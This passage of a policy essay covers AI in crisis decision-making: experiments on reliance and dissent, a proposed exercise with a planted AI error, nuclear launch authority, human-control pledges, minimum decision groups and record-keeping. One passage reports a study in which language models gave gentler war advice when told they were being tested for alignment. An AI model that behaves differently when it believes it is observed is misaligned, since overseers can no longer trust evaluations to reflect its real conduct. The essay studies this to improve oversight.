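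Reliance also depends on what the AI leaves for people to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 volunteers to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one. A simulated AI let some volunteers choose any of the six and limited others to four, two or one. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked the volunteers how responsible they felt.

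Volunteers with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and less as though they had caused the crash. They also made faster and more accurate decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI always left them the correct action. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Volunteers could reject all the available actions, but did in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

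A paper with one recommendation for the leader to approve is the crisis-meeting version of the single option. The experiment suggests that such a leader may feel less responsible for the result, although the public and the law will still hold the leader responsible. The result for two options is more worrying, because a leader whose AI has cut six courses of action to two may feel fully in charge and not notice that anything is missing. The drone AI removed only bad options, but an AI that drafts options for a president may remove a good one. Someone at the meeting should therefore know what the staff or the AI discarded, and the chair should ask that person for the best discarded option before the leader chooses.

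The volunteers had no experience overseeing drones, nothing real was at stake, and the researchers measured only what people said they felt. A prime minister who has to face the families of dead sailors may feel responsible no matter how many options the paper contained.

### Whether a group catches what one person misses

How much adding people to a meeting helps catch errors depends on how carefully each person checks and whether they speak up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of six participants has a 20 percent chance of spotting an error in an AI-assisted briefing. If they all check independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 74 percent. If each reads less carefully because five others are also reading, and the individual chance falls to 5 percent, the group's chance is only 26 percent, hardly better than that of one careful reader. If everyone checks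 carefully but those who spot the error mention it only half the time, the chance that the meeting hears about it is 47 percent.

Power affects that last figure, and one experiment tested whether an AI could help. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior." The groups discussed by text whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the juniors toward a bolder choice than the seniors', and the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus.

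Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a chatbot regularly posted objections to the majority's view. In the other half, the junior could also send the chatbot a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know this, so the junior could in theory disagree without risk.

When the chatbot raised its own objections, the juniors had a better experience. They rated the process 4.92 out of 7 on average, against 3.79 without AI, and some said they felt less alone in disagreeing, but their sense of safety in speaking up barely changed. Juniors who had the secret channel rated the process lower, at 2.92, and their sense of safety fell to 3.17, from 4.25 without AI. Several felt that the group had dismissed their ideas, and one senior explained why: "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

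Only 12 juniors tried each version, in role-played office decisions with no correct answer, so the experiment measured how people felt, not whether the groups chose better. The seniors got their preferred option about 80 percent of the time. Even so, the experiment is a reason to avoid using a chatbot to raise officials' objections anonymously. An official who is afraid to contradict the leader might welcome this, but the leader may find a chatbot easier to dismiss than a person. Hiding who made the objection also means nobody can ask that person what it is based on. It is safer to let the AI produce objections openly to start the discussion, and to have a senior participant take up any that matter and insist on an answer. The chair should invite any junior official who has an objection to state it.

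None of these experiments gave groups and individuals the same wrong advice and counted how often each corrected it. Jaffer and Jones compared people with an AI, Kahn and colleagues tested people one at a time, and Lee and colleagues gave their groups no error to find. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step.

### An exercise a government could run

A government could test how people and AI advise together by giving many teams the same simulated crisis, varying who attends, and planting an error in the AI's advice on a question whose correct answer the organizers know.

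Suppose an undersea cable that carries most of a country's internet traffic has failed. An AI-assisted assessment places a foreign research ship directly above the cable at that moment, and the navy proposes to board the ship. But the AI compared a ship-tracking log kept in local time with a record of the failure kept in universal time, three hours behind, without converting the times. The ship had crossed the cable three hours before the failure and, at 12 knots, was 36 nautical miles away when the cable failed. The log is in an appendix, with the time zone printed at the top.

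Several kinds of participant could find the mistake. A naval officer might check the time zone out of habit, the AI specialist might notice that nobody had given it to the system, and an ambassador might know from the port authorities where the ship was that afternoon. Every team should get the same folder. If only one team received the log, the organizers couldn't tell whether differences in the results came from the log or from who was present.

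| Who attends | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| The decider alone | How often one person catches the error |
| The decider and two close advisers | Whether a trusted circle checks more than one person does |
| A full group without an AI specialist | Whether knowledge of ships, law and diplomacy is enough |
| The same group with a specialist who has read the whole exchange with the AI | Whether someone who knows the system makes a difference |

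Each team should also handle a second crisis in which the AI is right. Otherwise, a team that rejects everything the AI produces would get a perfect score. The organizers should vary which case comes first and reveal the error only after both, because a team that has just learned it was fooled will check the next case line by line.

The person playing the decider should start by calling the assessment convincing. People find it hardest to object when the leader likes the AI's answer, so a government needs to know whether its arrangements work then. Halfway through, everyone should privately write down how likely they think it is that the ship cut the cable, and any doubts they have. Comparing these notes with a recording of the discussion shows whether nobody noticed the error or somebody noticed and kept quiet. More specialists might help a team that missed the error, but a team in which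 somebody kept quiet needs a chair who asks people for their doubts.

The organizers should then record whether the decider stopped the boarding, and how long it took after someone first raised the problem. If specialists regularly find the error and deciders go ahead anyway, adding more specialists won't help.

All the teams should receive the same written AI assessment, fixed in advance, because a live system might make the error for one team but not another. If teams can ask follow-up questions, an operator should save every question and answer.

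The organizers should also make sure that nothing the AI reads suggests a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the time he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score was lower with that sentence, and the average fell from about 21 to 7. The chance of winning had the most influence on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the most influence for 12 models with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to winning and to public support.

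Chupilkin used one unusually blunt sentence and a very simple scenario, and he does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But a government that types "this is an exercise" into its AI could get gentler advice than it would in a real crisis. Before the exercise, organizers can ask the system their questions with and without such words and see whether the answers differ. Leaving the words out doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the scenario as real, since other details may reveal that it is an exercise.

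If the organizers take out those labels, a realistic false assessment could escape into real channels. American planes have already taken off in response to an AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship. The organizers should run the exercise on an isolated system, mark every page that people see, and collect the folders afterward.

Participants have to know that they are in an exercise and that the papers may contain mistakes made by people or machines. This will make them more watchful than on an ordinary night, so every arrangement will probably score better than it would in real use. Comparing the arrangements is therefore more useful than looking at any single score.

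The organizers would need about 24 teams for each arrangement to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing one that catches the error 30 percent of the time from one that catches it 70 percent of the time. Detecting smaller differences would require many more teams. With four arrangements, and eight or nine people in a full group, the test would need about 500 people. Ministers can't fill that many places, but people from staff colleges and diplomatic academies could, as could recently retired officials.

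A government that can manage only six teams per arrangement should treat the exercise as a rehearsal, because an arrangement that catches the error only 60 percent of the time would still have about one chance in twenty of succeeding with all six teams. The sessions could still reveal problems, for instance that nobody knew who was allowed to call the ship's captain. At least one session should include the real ministers and their deputies, because cadets and retired ambassadors can't show how this cabinet behaves when its leader is in a hurry.

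The same sessions can test the benefit that the George Mason players described. After a team decides, an operator asks the AI what the team has overlooked, and the team records whether any suggestions would have changed its choice or preparations. If few would have, the government can drop that step to save time.

Test results will go out of date because companies can change a model without notice, and staff who have learned to handle one system may misjudge the next. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the people who run the system can put the test questions to it again, which takes a day or two. The full exercise takes much longer, and the best time to run it is when a new leader starts, before their first real crisis if possible.

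## Set the smallest acceptable group for a decision due in minutes

Even a group that has rehearsed together needs time to talk, and some decisions leave hardly any. Nuclear launch is the extreme case. A president who believes missiles are on their way might have to choose before half the people who should be consulted have reached a phone. Americans have argued for decades about how few people should be enough to make that decision, and much of the argument applies to any crisis that allows only minutes.

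### One person's decision

In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power called *sole authority*. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, President Truman established it at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the rule that the president decides, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* recounts. The federation thinks the power rests largely on policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. The disagreement affects how hard the power would be to limit, because a tradition is easier to change than the Constitution.

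If sensors detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. They would describe the attack, say how sure they were, and explain the options. An aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase called the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president could choose one or, if there was time, ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to draw up another. The president would then give identifying codes from a personal card and send the order.

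Nobody else on the call has a vote. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. His role was to help confirm that the order came from the president and that the president was fully informed. The Congressional Research Service's account doesn't list the secretary of state or the attorney general as participants, so the president might hear only from the department that would carry out the order.

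Officers must obey a legal order and refuse one that is plainly illegal. When an order's legality is unclear, their position is uncertain. A 2017 Senate hearing considered what would happen if a president ignored a military lawyer's advice that a launch was illegal. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, said he would reply, "I have a question about this, and I'm not ready to proceed." Asked what would happen next, he said, "Well, I don't know." The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

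The president could also bypass the generals and give the order to someone more junior. Bruce Blair, who was a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that there was "really no latitude to question an order" at his level. Launching a land-based missile takes at least two officers acting together, but they check that the order is genuine without judging whether it is wise.

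A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending an order use up much of that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate.

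That deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, and bombers could leave their bases early, so a president can wait and still retaliate. Waiting could have terrible consequences, but the president would learn within the half hour if the alarm was false. A president considering using nuclear weapons first would usually have even more time.

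### Arguments over a second approval

Blair spent years pushing for tighter controls, yet in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* he credited the present procedure with keeping the decision out of military hands and letting the country respond quickly to missiles. Supporters of sole authority can also argue that an enemy might be more tempted to attack if one missing or reluctant official could block the reply.

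*The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) proposes that, before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary certify in writing that the order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Both officials are civilians. Retaliation against a nuclear attack would need neither certification, so the rule would not slow it down.

Consultation is already part of the standard procedure, but Betts and Waxman point out that a president can change the procedure or ignore it. They concede that a delay could matter if an enemy was visibly preparing to launch. Even then, they think an unnecessary nuclear war is the worse risk, and they would rather prepare conventional forces to strike in that situation. The rule could take the form of an executive order, which a president could waive, but doing so would alarm two departments. A statute would give officers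 firmer grounds to resist an irrational order, but a president might call it unconstitutional, and courts have tended to avoid such disputes.

A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would go further and require Congress to declare war and explicitly authorize nuclear use before a first strike. Rachel Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* describes the bill and argues against any such limits. Dumbacher thinks such bills are unlikely to advance, although 61 percent of Americans in one recent poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

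These proposals do little about a false alarm. Betts and Waxman write that a second signature would also guard against faulty sensors that report an attack, but they exempt retaliation, and a president who believed the false report would think the exemption applied. A president who decides that an attack is under way therefore also decides that no one else has to approve the response. If an AI helped to misclassify radar tracks as missiles, its mistake would remove the second approval when the president most needed it.

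The exemption can also be wider than theirs, which lets one person decide alone more often. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, counts a response to a chemical or biological attack as retaliation, and also a response to a conventional attack that threatens the state's existence.

### What governments have promised about human control

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

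The United States had already made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and its October 2024 framework for AI in national security. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A Senate bill, S. 4113, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

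The newest promise covers more than nuclear weapons but is less exact. President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said humans should be involved in "any" military decision the AI makes, which is much broader. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, as of November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding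 would work.

A president could order a launch alone, after reading a warning written by an AI, without breaking any of these promises. Bessent's version even refers to a human in the singular. Congress wrote of "actions" in the plural, but it meant the steps officers take to carry out an order after the president has decided. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment while in government, writes that it ensures only humans can decide to use nuclear weapons, and she describes the president as the final check on the military, the intelligence agencies and their machines.

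Governments have a reason to leave the number out of the promises, because an enemy who saw a published minimum would know how many officials to kill or cut off. But a government can set the number in secret, and the promises don't commit any government to doing even that.

### Whether AI buys time or uses it up

AI could help a small group if it gave the group more time to decide. Sarah Mineiro, formerly of the Pentagon, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, argued over this in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) on AI in nuclear command and control.

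Mineiro pointed out that a missile's flight time is fixed, so if machines sort the sensor data and work out flight paths faster, the person deciding has more time to think. She would allow AI almost everywhere in the system except in releasing the weapons automatically, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the sake of the debate. She also did not want AI to draft the response.

Scharre agreed that extra time would be valuable but doubted that AI would provide it. A leader who doesn't know whether to trust an algorithm's prediction has one more uncertainty to resolve in the same few minutes. Scharre also argued that such a system would fail in a real crisis because there is no data from a nuclear war to train it on. AI has improved a great deal since January 2025, but there is still no such data to test it against.

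Scharre's best example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received an alert in 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew the satellite warning system was new, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. One person who knew the system's weaknesses was enough. In 2003, the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft because its crews, though formally in control, did not understand what it was doing. A second person as poorly informed would probably have made no difference.

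The two speakers were closer by the end. Scharre accepted that AI could identify a mobile missile launcher in an image, since there are plenty of examples to learn from and a clear right answer, but he rejected using it to predict a surprise attack. Mineiro said AI was most useful early, in planning and identification, and less suitable as the decision approached. The moderator asked her whether anyone could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information and something went wrong, and she said they could not always do so.

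### Counting the minutes

Any government might have to decide whether to shoot down an aircraft, though most will never have to decide on a nuclear launch. Suppose an airliner stops answering its radio and turns toward a capital city 12 minutes away. An AI-assisted system rates the flight path as a probable attack, and the air force asks the prime minister for permission to shoot the plane down. The briefing takes 4 minutes and getting the order to a fighter pilot takes 2, which leaves the prime minister 6 minutes to decide.

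If six people each speak for one minute, they use all of those 6 minutes and nobody has time to reply. If only three people speak, the prime minister has 3 minutes left to question them. Waiting 2 minutes for a minister to connect would also use up a third of the discussion time.

If leaders have six hours to decide and act, setting aside an hour to check the evidence and an hour to carry out the decision leaves 240 minutes for a meeting. Twelve people can each speak twice for 5 minutes, which takes 120 minutes and leaves 120 for questions. Someone can raise a doubt in the first round and have an answer by the second.

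| Time available | Briefing or checking | Carrying out the order | Left to deliberate | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | Six people for 1 minute each and no questions, or three people and 3 minutes of questions |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Six people for 3 minutes each, and 22 minutes of questions |
| 6 hours | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | Twelve people for 5 minutes each, twice, and 120 minutes of questions |

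The same arithmetic can test Mineiro's claim. If AI cuts the airliner briefing from 4 minutes to 2, the group has 8 minutes instead of 6. But if the prime minister asks why the system rated the plane as hostile and the answer takes 3 minutes, the group has only 5 left, one fewer than without the AI. The group gains time only if its members already know how often the system is wrong about aircraft that have lost their radios.

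Before cutting the group, the convener should find out where the deadline comes from. No official can change a deadline set by the plane's speed, but if a staff paper gives the leader until noon to choose, the convener can ask whoever picked noon why they did.

### How small the group can get

The smallest acceptable group seems to be four people. One decides, one commands the operation, one challenges the plan, and one both assesses the evidence and explains the AI's output. This separates the jobs that one person shouldn't combine. In a longer meeting, several people would share the fourth role.

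For the airliner, the prime minister would be on the line with the air defense commander, a senior air traffic controller and the attorney general. The controller knows which parts of the warning came from the AI and what the plane reported earlier, such as an electrical fault an hour ago. The attorney general can ask what else would explain the turn and whether the law allows the air force to shoot down civilians. There is no time to include a diplomat or finance minister, and an open recording of the call has to replace the note-taker.

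The minimum of four people is based on judgment rather than experiment. Four would be too many if the government had only 3 minutes to decide. A system that must react in seconds, such as a ship's defense against an incoming missile, leaves no time for a meeting, so the people who matter are those who set its rules months earlier.

### What to settle beforehand, and how it can fail

A government should name the four in advance and give each a deputy, because choosing them during the crisis would use up the time they need. If each of the three advisers can join within a minute 90 percent of the time, all three will be there only about 73 percent of the time. If each has a deputy who is just as easy to reach, the chance of filling all three roles within a minute rises to about 97 percent.

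That calculation assumes the calls fail independently, and they may not. A minister and deputy at the same state dinner are both out of reach. Betts and Waxman note that senior officials were not always immediately available in nuclear exercises and false-warning incidents. A list of names also goes out of date with every reshuffle, so someone should call everyone on it unannounced a few times a year and time how long they take to answer.

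Deputies create another danger if they can replace an official who refuses. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the third in line carried out the order. The rule should let a deputy stand in for an official who can't be reached, but not for one who has refused.

A compulsory minimum can also block a legitimate order. Mineiro described the standard for nuclear weapons as "always/never": they must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever use them otherwise. A minimum group helps prevent unauthorized use, but an enemy can stop a valid order by cutting off one official. If the leader can waive the minimum, an impatient leader will do so. A government has to decide which failure it fears more, and the answer can differ between retaliation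 and a first strike. Even when the full group is present, the meeting can be a formality. In South Korea, Yoon went on television as soon as he had his quorum.

Secure communications let the four take part remotely. According to the Congressional Research Service, American nuclear command systems have to support conferences between decision-makers at all times, including during and after an attack. Few other crisis groups have systems as robust. A minister may have a secure phone but not the password, or may be in a car with people who are not cleared to listen. Officials then turn to an ordinary messaging app, or the minister hears half the briefing and says nothing. Testing the equipment from ministers' homes and cars would reveal some of these problems. Each member also needs a way to prove their identity, as the president does with codes, because a voice on a bad line is easy to imitate.

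The group also needs a rule for when neither a member nor their deputy answers. It could wait 60 seconds and then go on, with the chair saying aloud who is missing and what that person would have been asked. Silence must not count as agreement, and an AI's answer must not replace the missing person's. An aide who wants to avoid an objection could abuse this rule by calling the likely objector last. An automatic system that calls everyone at once makes this harder.

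When fewer than four people are present, the leader should prefer a step that can be undone. A nuclear missile cannot be recalled after launch, according to NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, but bombers can turn back after takeoff. In the airliner case, the prime minister could send fighters to fly alongside and look into the cockpit before deciding on anything else. A proposal to "decide under attack" would apply the same idea to retaliation, with the president choosing to strike back but delaying the strike until a set hour. Dumbacher expects the military to reject it because it might weaken deterrence and allies' confidence.

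Reversible steps can also make a crisis worse. Bombers taking off to escape an attack may look to the other side like the start of one, and Betts and Waxman warn that it may be impossible during a crisis to tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fighter alongside the airliner might frighten a confused pilot into a sudden turn, which the AI would rate as further evidence of an attack. Sending fighters also uses up minutes, so before sending them the prime minister has to set a deadline for the final decision.

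## Keep a record that outsiders can review

A *record* is the preserved evidence of who took part, what they heard, what anyone asked the AI, and why the decider made that choice. People soon stop taking notes when a decision is due in minutes, so in the airliner example an open recording of the call replaces the note-taker. That recording may later be the only evidence a court or committee can compare with the participants' memories. The convener should settle what the record will contain before a crisis, because nobody will have time to do so during one.

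### What a usable record holds

| Item | What a later reviewer can establish |
|---|---|
| Participants, with the times they joined and left | Who could have objected at the moment of decision |
| People left out, the reason, and who chose to leave them out | Whether the reason was true, and whom to question about it |
| The AI product, its version, its settings and any standing instructions | Whether a known fault affected the system that day |
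| Every question, attached document and answer, including discarded ones | Whether the wording steered the answer, and whether staff chose the most welcome reply |
| Who saw each answer, when, and whether in full | Who relied on someone else's summary |
| Objections, with the objector's name and the reply | Whether a warning reached the decider and what became of it |
| The decider's grounds, written before the outcome | Whether the AI's claim affected the choice, and whether the explanation changed later |

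Arrival and departure times can change what an inquiry concludes. Suppose that in the cargo ship example the ambassador leaves the call at 2:05, the AI's estimate reaches the group at 2:10, and the prime minister orders the search at 2:20. A plain list of names would include the ambassador, and the prime minister could truthfully claim that no diplomat had disputed the estimate. The times would show the inquiry that the ambassador left before the estimate arrived.

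The record should identify the model version as well as the AI product, because the model behind a product can change. It should also include any standing instructions hidden from the user and any material the system carried over from earlier conversations. With this record, a reviewer can put the same question to the same version fifty times. If 46 of the answers mention a risk that the leader's answer omitted, the leader was unlucky. If none do, the question or the system was at fault. Companies withdraw old versions, so staff should run this test within days and file the results.

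The record should include discarded answers, because an aide can keep asking a chatbot until it agrees. If the chatbot endorses a plan one time in five, an aide who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one endorsement. If the aide files only that answer, the chatbot will appear to have simply supported the plan.

The decider can state the grounds for the decision in two sentences, such as "I am ordering the search because of the intercepts. I would have ordered it without the AI's estimate." This statement is more reliable than a memoir, but leaders may write it with an inquiry in mind, so reviewers have to compare it with the rest of the record.

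A record is of little use if the leader's office can secretly alter it. A standard computer program can turn any file into a short string of characters that changes if even a comma in the file changes. If the recorder deposits this string with the national archives that night, an investigator can later check whether anyone has edited the file since, and the archivists learn nothing about its contents. A second agency should hold a sealed copy, because a destroyed file can't be recovered from the string.

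### The letter about the president's chatbots

American law may already require the White House to keep the AI part of such a record. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, argued this in a letter to President Trump on October 28, 2026, six days before the midterm elections. Four weeks earlier, TIME had reported that Trump had questioned Grok about Venezuela.

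House Judiciary Committee Democrats cite the Presidential Records Act of 1978, under which the United States owns presidential records. The definition they cite covers documentary material that the president, the president's immediate staff or advisers in the Executive Office "created or received" in activities relating to the president's official or ceremonial duties. It can therefore cover a chatbot's answers as well as the questions. It also covers any part of a document that staff can reasonably separate from the rest, so archivists could keep an exchange about Venezuela even if Trump's lawyers considered the rest of the session personal.

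The argument is strong for a question an aide types on a White House computer, but it is harder to apply to the Oval Office session because nobody has reported whose device and account Trump used. If he used Musk's, the transcript may exist only in Musk's account or on his company's computers. Congress addressed a similar gap in 2014, when it required the president and White House staff who send official messages from private accounts to copy them to an official account within 20 days. But that rule concerns systems people use to communicate with each other, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a conversation with a chatbot. Some consumer chatbots also have a temporary mode that deletes conversations after about a month. If Trump used that mode in December 2025, the transcript was probably gone by the end of January, nine months before the letter.

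Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11. MeriTalk reported that they wanted to know whether the White House logs conversations on commercial platforms, whether vendors can train their models on what staff enter, what staff may not enter, and whether anyone had already failed to preserve such records. The ten subjects they listed also included Trump's use of chatbots in front of outsiders such as Musk, according to IBTimes UK. The White House could have answered most of these questions without revealing any prompts, so the request was more modest than the letter's angry language suggests.

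The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* reported that a White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." This offers little reassurance because the two sides disagree about the law. The Justice Department concluded in April that the president need not obey the records act, and the official did not specify which records the White House considers "required".

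No news outlet appears to have reported that the briefing took place. Democrats won the House on November 3, and six days later White House counsel Will Scharf wrote to Garcia that the administration would "not be cowed by unlawful process". Garcia replied on the day the briefing was due that his committee would not be deterred (Skinner, 2026, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*). Their dispute was about Democratic investigations in general.

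On November 18 Garcia sent twelve more letters to officials, former officials and members of Trump's family. *Garcia Tells Trump's Sons, Kushner, Top Officials To Preserve Records* (Smith, 2026) lists subjects ranging from cryptocurrency to the Jeffrey Epstein files, but not chatbots. In two of the letters, Garcia asks Vice President Vance and Susie Wiles, the former chief of staff, to identify every administration meeting about the Epstein files. Without an attendance record, investigators have to rely on participants for such a list. Garcia can't compel anyone to answer until his party takes over the House in January.

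### Whether presidents have to keep records at all

For most of American history, presidents owned their papers. Martin Van Buren burned some of his, according to Salon's *DOJ Presidential Records Act argument threatens to send us back* (2026). Congress changed the rule after the Watergate scandal, when Richard Nixon tried to keep control of his tapes and documents.

On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose conclusions executive agencies treat as binding, issued an opinion that the 1978 Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that Congress had no valid legislative purpose and can't preserve presidential records "merely for the sake of posterity", according to Law&Crime's *DOJ waits 26 pages to reveal Mar-a-Lago rationale behind memo*. They acknowledged that historical papers had been lost under the old system and called this an accepted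 cost. The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional* reported that, according to a White House spokeswoman, Trump would still run a "rigorous records retention program" and staff could not delete emails and documents from the White House system. A voluntary program may work well for years, but the president can end it at any time, including when a record becomes embarrassing.

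Watchdog groups and historians sued, and one of the plaintiffs, the American Historical Association, says the administration refused to commit to preserving records on personal devices or in encrypted apps during the case. A leader's private chatbot conversations are most likely to be on a personal device.

On May 20, Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, held that the Presidential Records Act was probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to comply with it, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that he saw a "substantial risk" that the White House would erase documents and called the duty to preserve them a "modest restraint". Because the order applies to staff, it may not cover a question that the president types on his own phone.

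The administration appealed, and at the October 16 hearing the judges pressed its lawyer to say where a president's authority over official documents would end (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an earlier law on Nixon's papers, which helps the act's defenders, though that law applied to only one former president. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by late November. If the administration wins, a committee could still subpoena any chatbot exchanges that exist, but Raskin and Garcia's claim that the White House must keep them would lose its legal basis.

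### Agency guidance, and a British minister's ChatGPT history

Federal agencies follow a separate records law. The National Archives has told them to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on it in decision-making, conduct official business with it, or incorporate it into an agency system, FedScoop reported. The agencies themselves decide when a personal convenience becomes a record. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a code on a ship's manifest might consider it a convenience in the morning, then learn at noon that officers are planning a boarding because of the answer. Because the conversation may be gone by then, it is safer in a crisis to save everything and sort it afterward.

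A British case shows what the public can learn from such records. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. His department refused the first request because his history mixed personal and official use, then released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request. The department said the tool did not replace the advice he received from officials.

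The department found a minister's prompts, separated out the official ones and published them, which weakens any claim that this is impractical. But the questions were harmless. If Kyle had asked about a blockade, New Scientist would probably have received nothing, because British law exempts material that would endanger national security and lets departments withhold information about policy they are still forming.

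The American act of 1978 requires records to be preserved but gives the public no access while the president is in office. In Britain, people can request ministers' records within weeks, but the request is useless if nobody saved the conversation. A government that wants outsiders to be able to review AI advice needs to require that it be saved and give them a way to see it.

### What the Signal chat preserved

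The medium leaders use for a discussion can determine both who is present and what record survives. In March 2025 Michael Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, set up a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. He added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to the group. According to The Guardian, Waltz's phone had saved Goldberg's number under the name of a government spokesman.

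Goldberg read the discussion for two days, and nobody remarked on his presence. He was a participant, since he could also have typed a message. In the White House Situation Room, somebody would have noticed him enter. The members he listed included the vice president, several cabinet secretaries and their aides, but no serving military officer.

In the chat, Vance wrote that the group was making a mistake and suggested a month's delay. Hegseth answered that waiting risked a leak. Stephen Miller, a senior aide, then wrote that, as he had heard it, the president had given a green light, and the argument soon ended. A reviewer can learn more from this exchange than from most minutes, including that the group settled the question based on one aide's recollection of what the president wanted.

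Waltz had set some of the messages to disappear after one week and others after four. The public has the text because someone who should not have been in the chat kept a copy. After a watchdog group sued, a judge ordered officials to preserve the remaining messages. The CIA later told the court that a copy taken from director John Ratcliffe's phone on March 31 contained none of the substantive messages.

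The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In a report published in December 2025, the inspectors found that Hegseth had used his personal phone to send the number of aircraft and the times of strikes over hostile territory, about two to four hours in advance. The details matched those in a military email marked secret. The inspectors accepted that Hegseth, as defense secretary, could decide what is classified. But they concluded that he had put the mission and the pilots at risk, and that he had broken Pentagon policy by using a personal phone and an unapproved app to send this information.

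The inspectors also found that the Pentagon had not kept the messages as official records, though it was required to. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. The Pentagon supplied only part of the chat, so the inspectors relied on The Atlantic's version for the rest. Hegseth called the result "total exoneration", despite the findings on risk, policy and records.

An app that saves messages automatically may not keep them secure. In May 2025 a photograph showed Waltz using a modified version of Signal that archives conversations, and within days a hacker had broken into the supplier's systems. A government should hold the archive itself. If participants use an ordinary messaging app, the recorder can at least join the group, turn off the deletion timer and copy the conversation to an official system the same day. Anyone who pastes in an AI's answer should include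 the question too.

### Candor and secrecy

The Trump administration argues that keeping so many records burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from being honest with the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Twenty-five former senior national security officials told the appeals court that, in their experience, the Presidential Records Act does neither, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). Several of them are prominent critics of Trump, and American Oversight is a plaintiff in the case. Neither side has offered a measurement of candor, which would be hard to measure.

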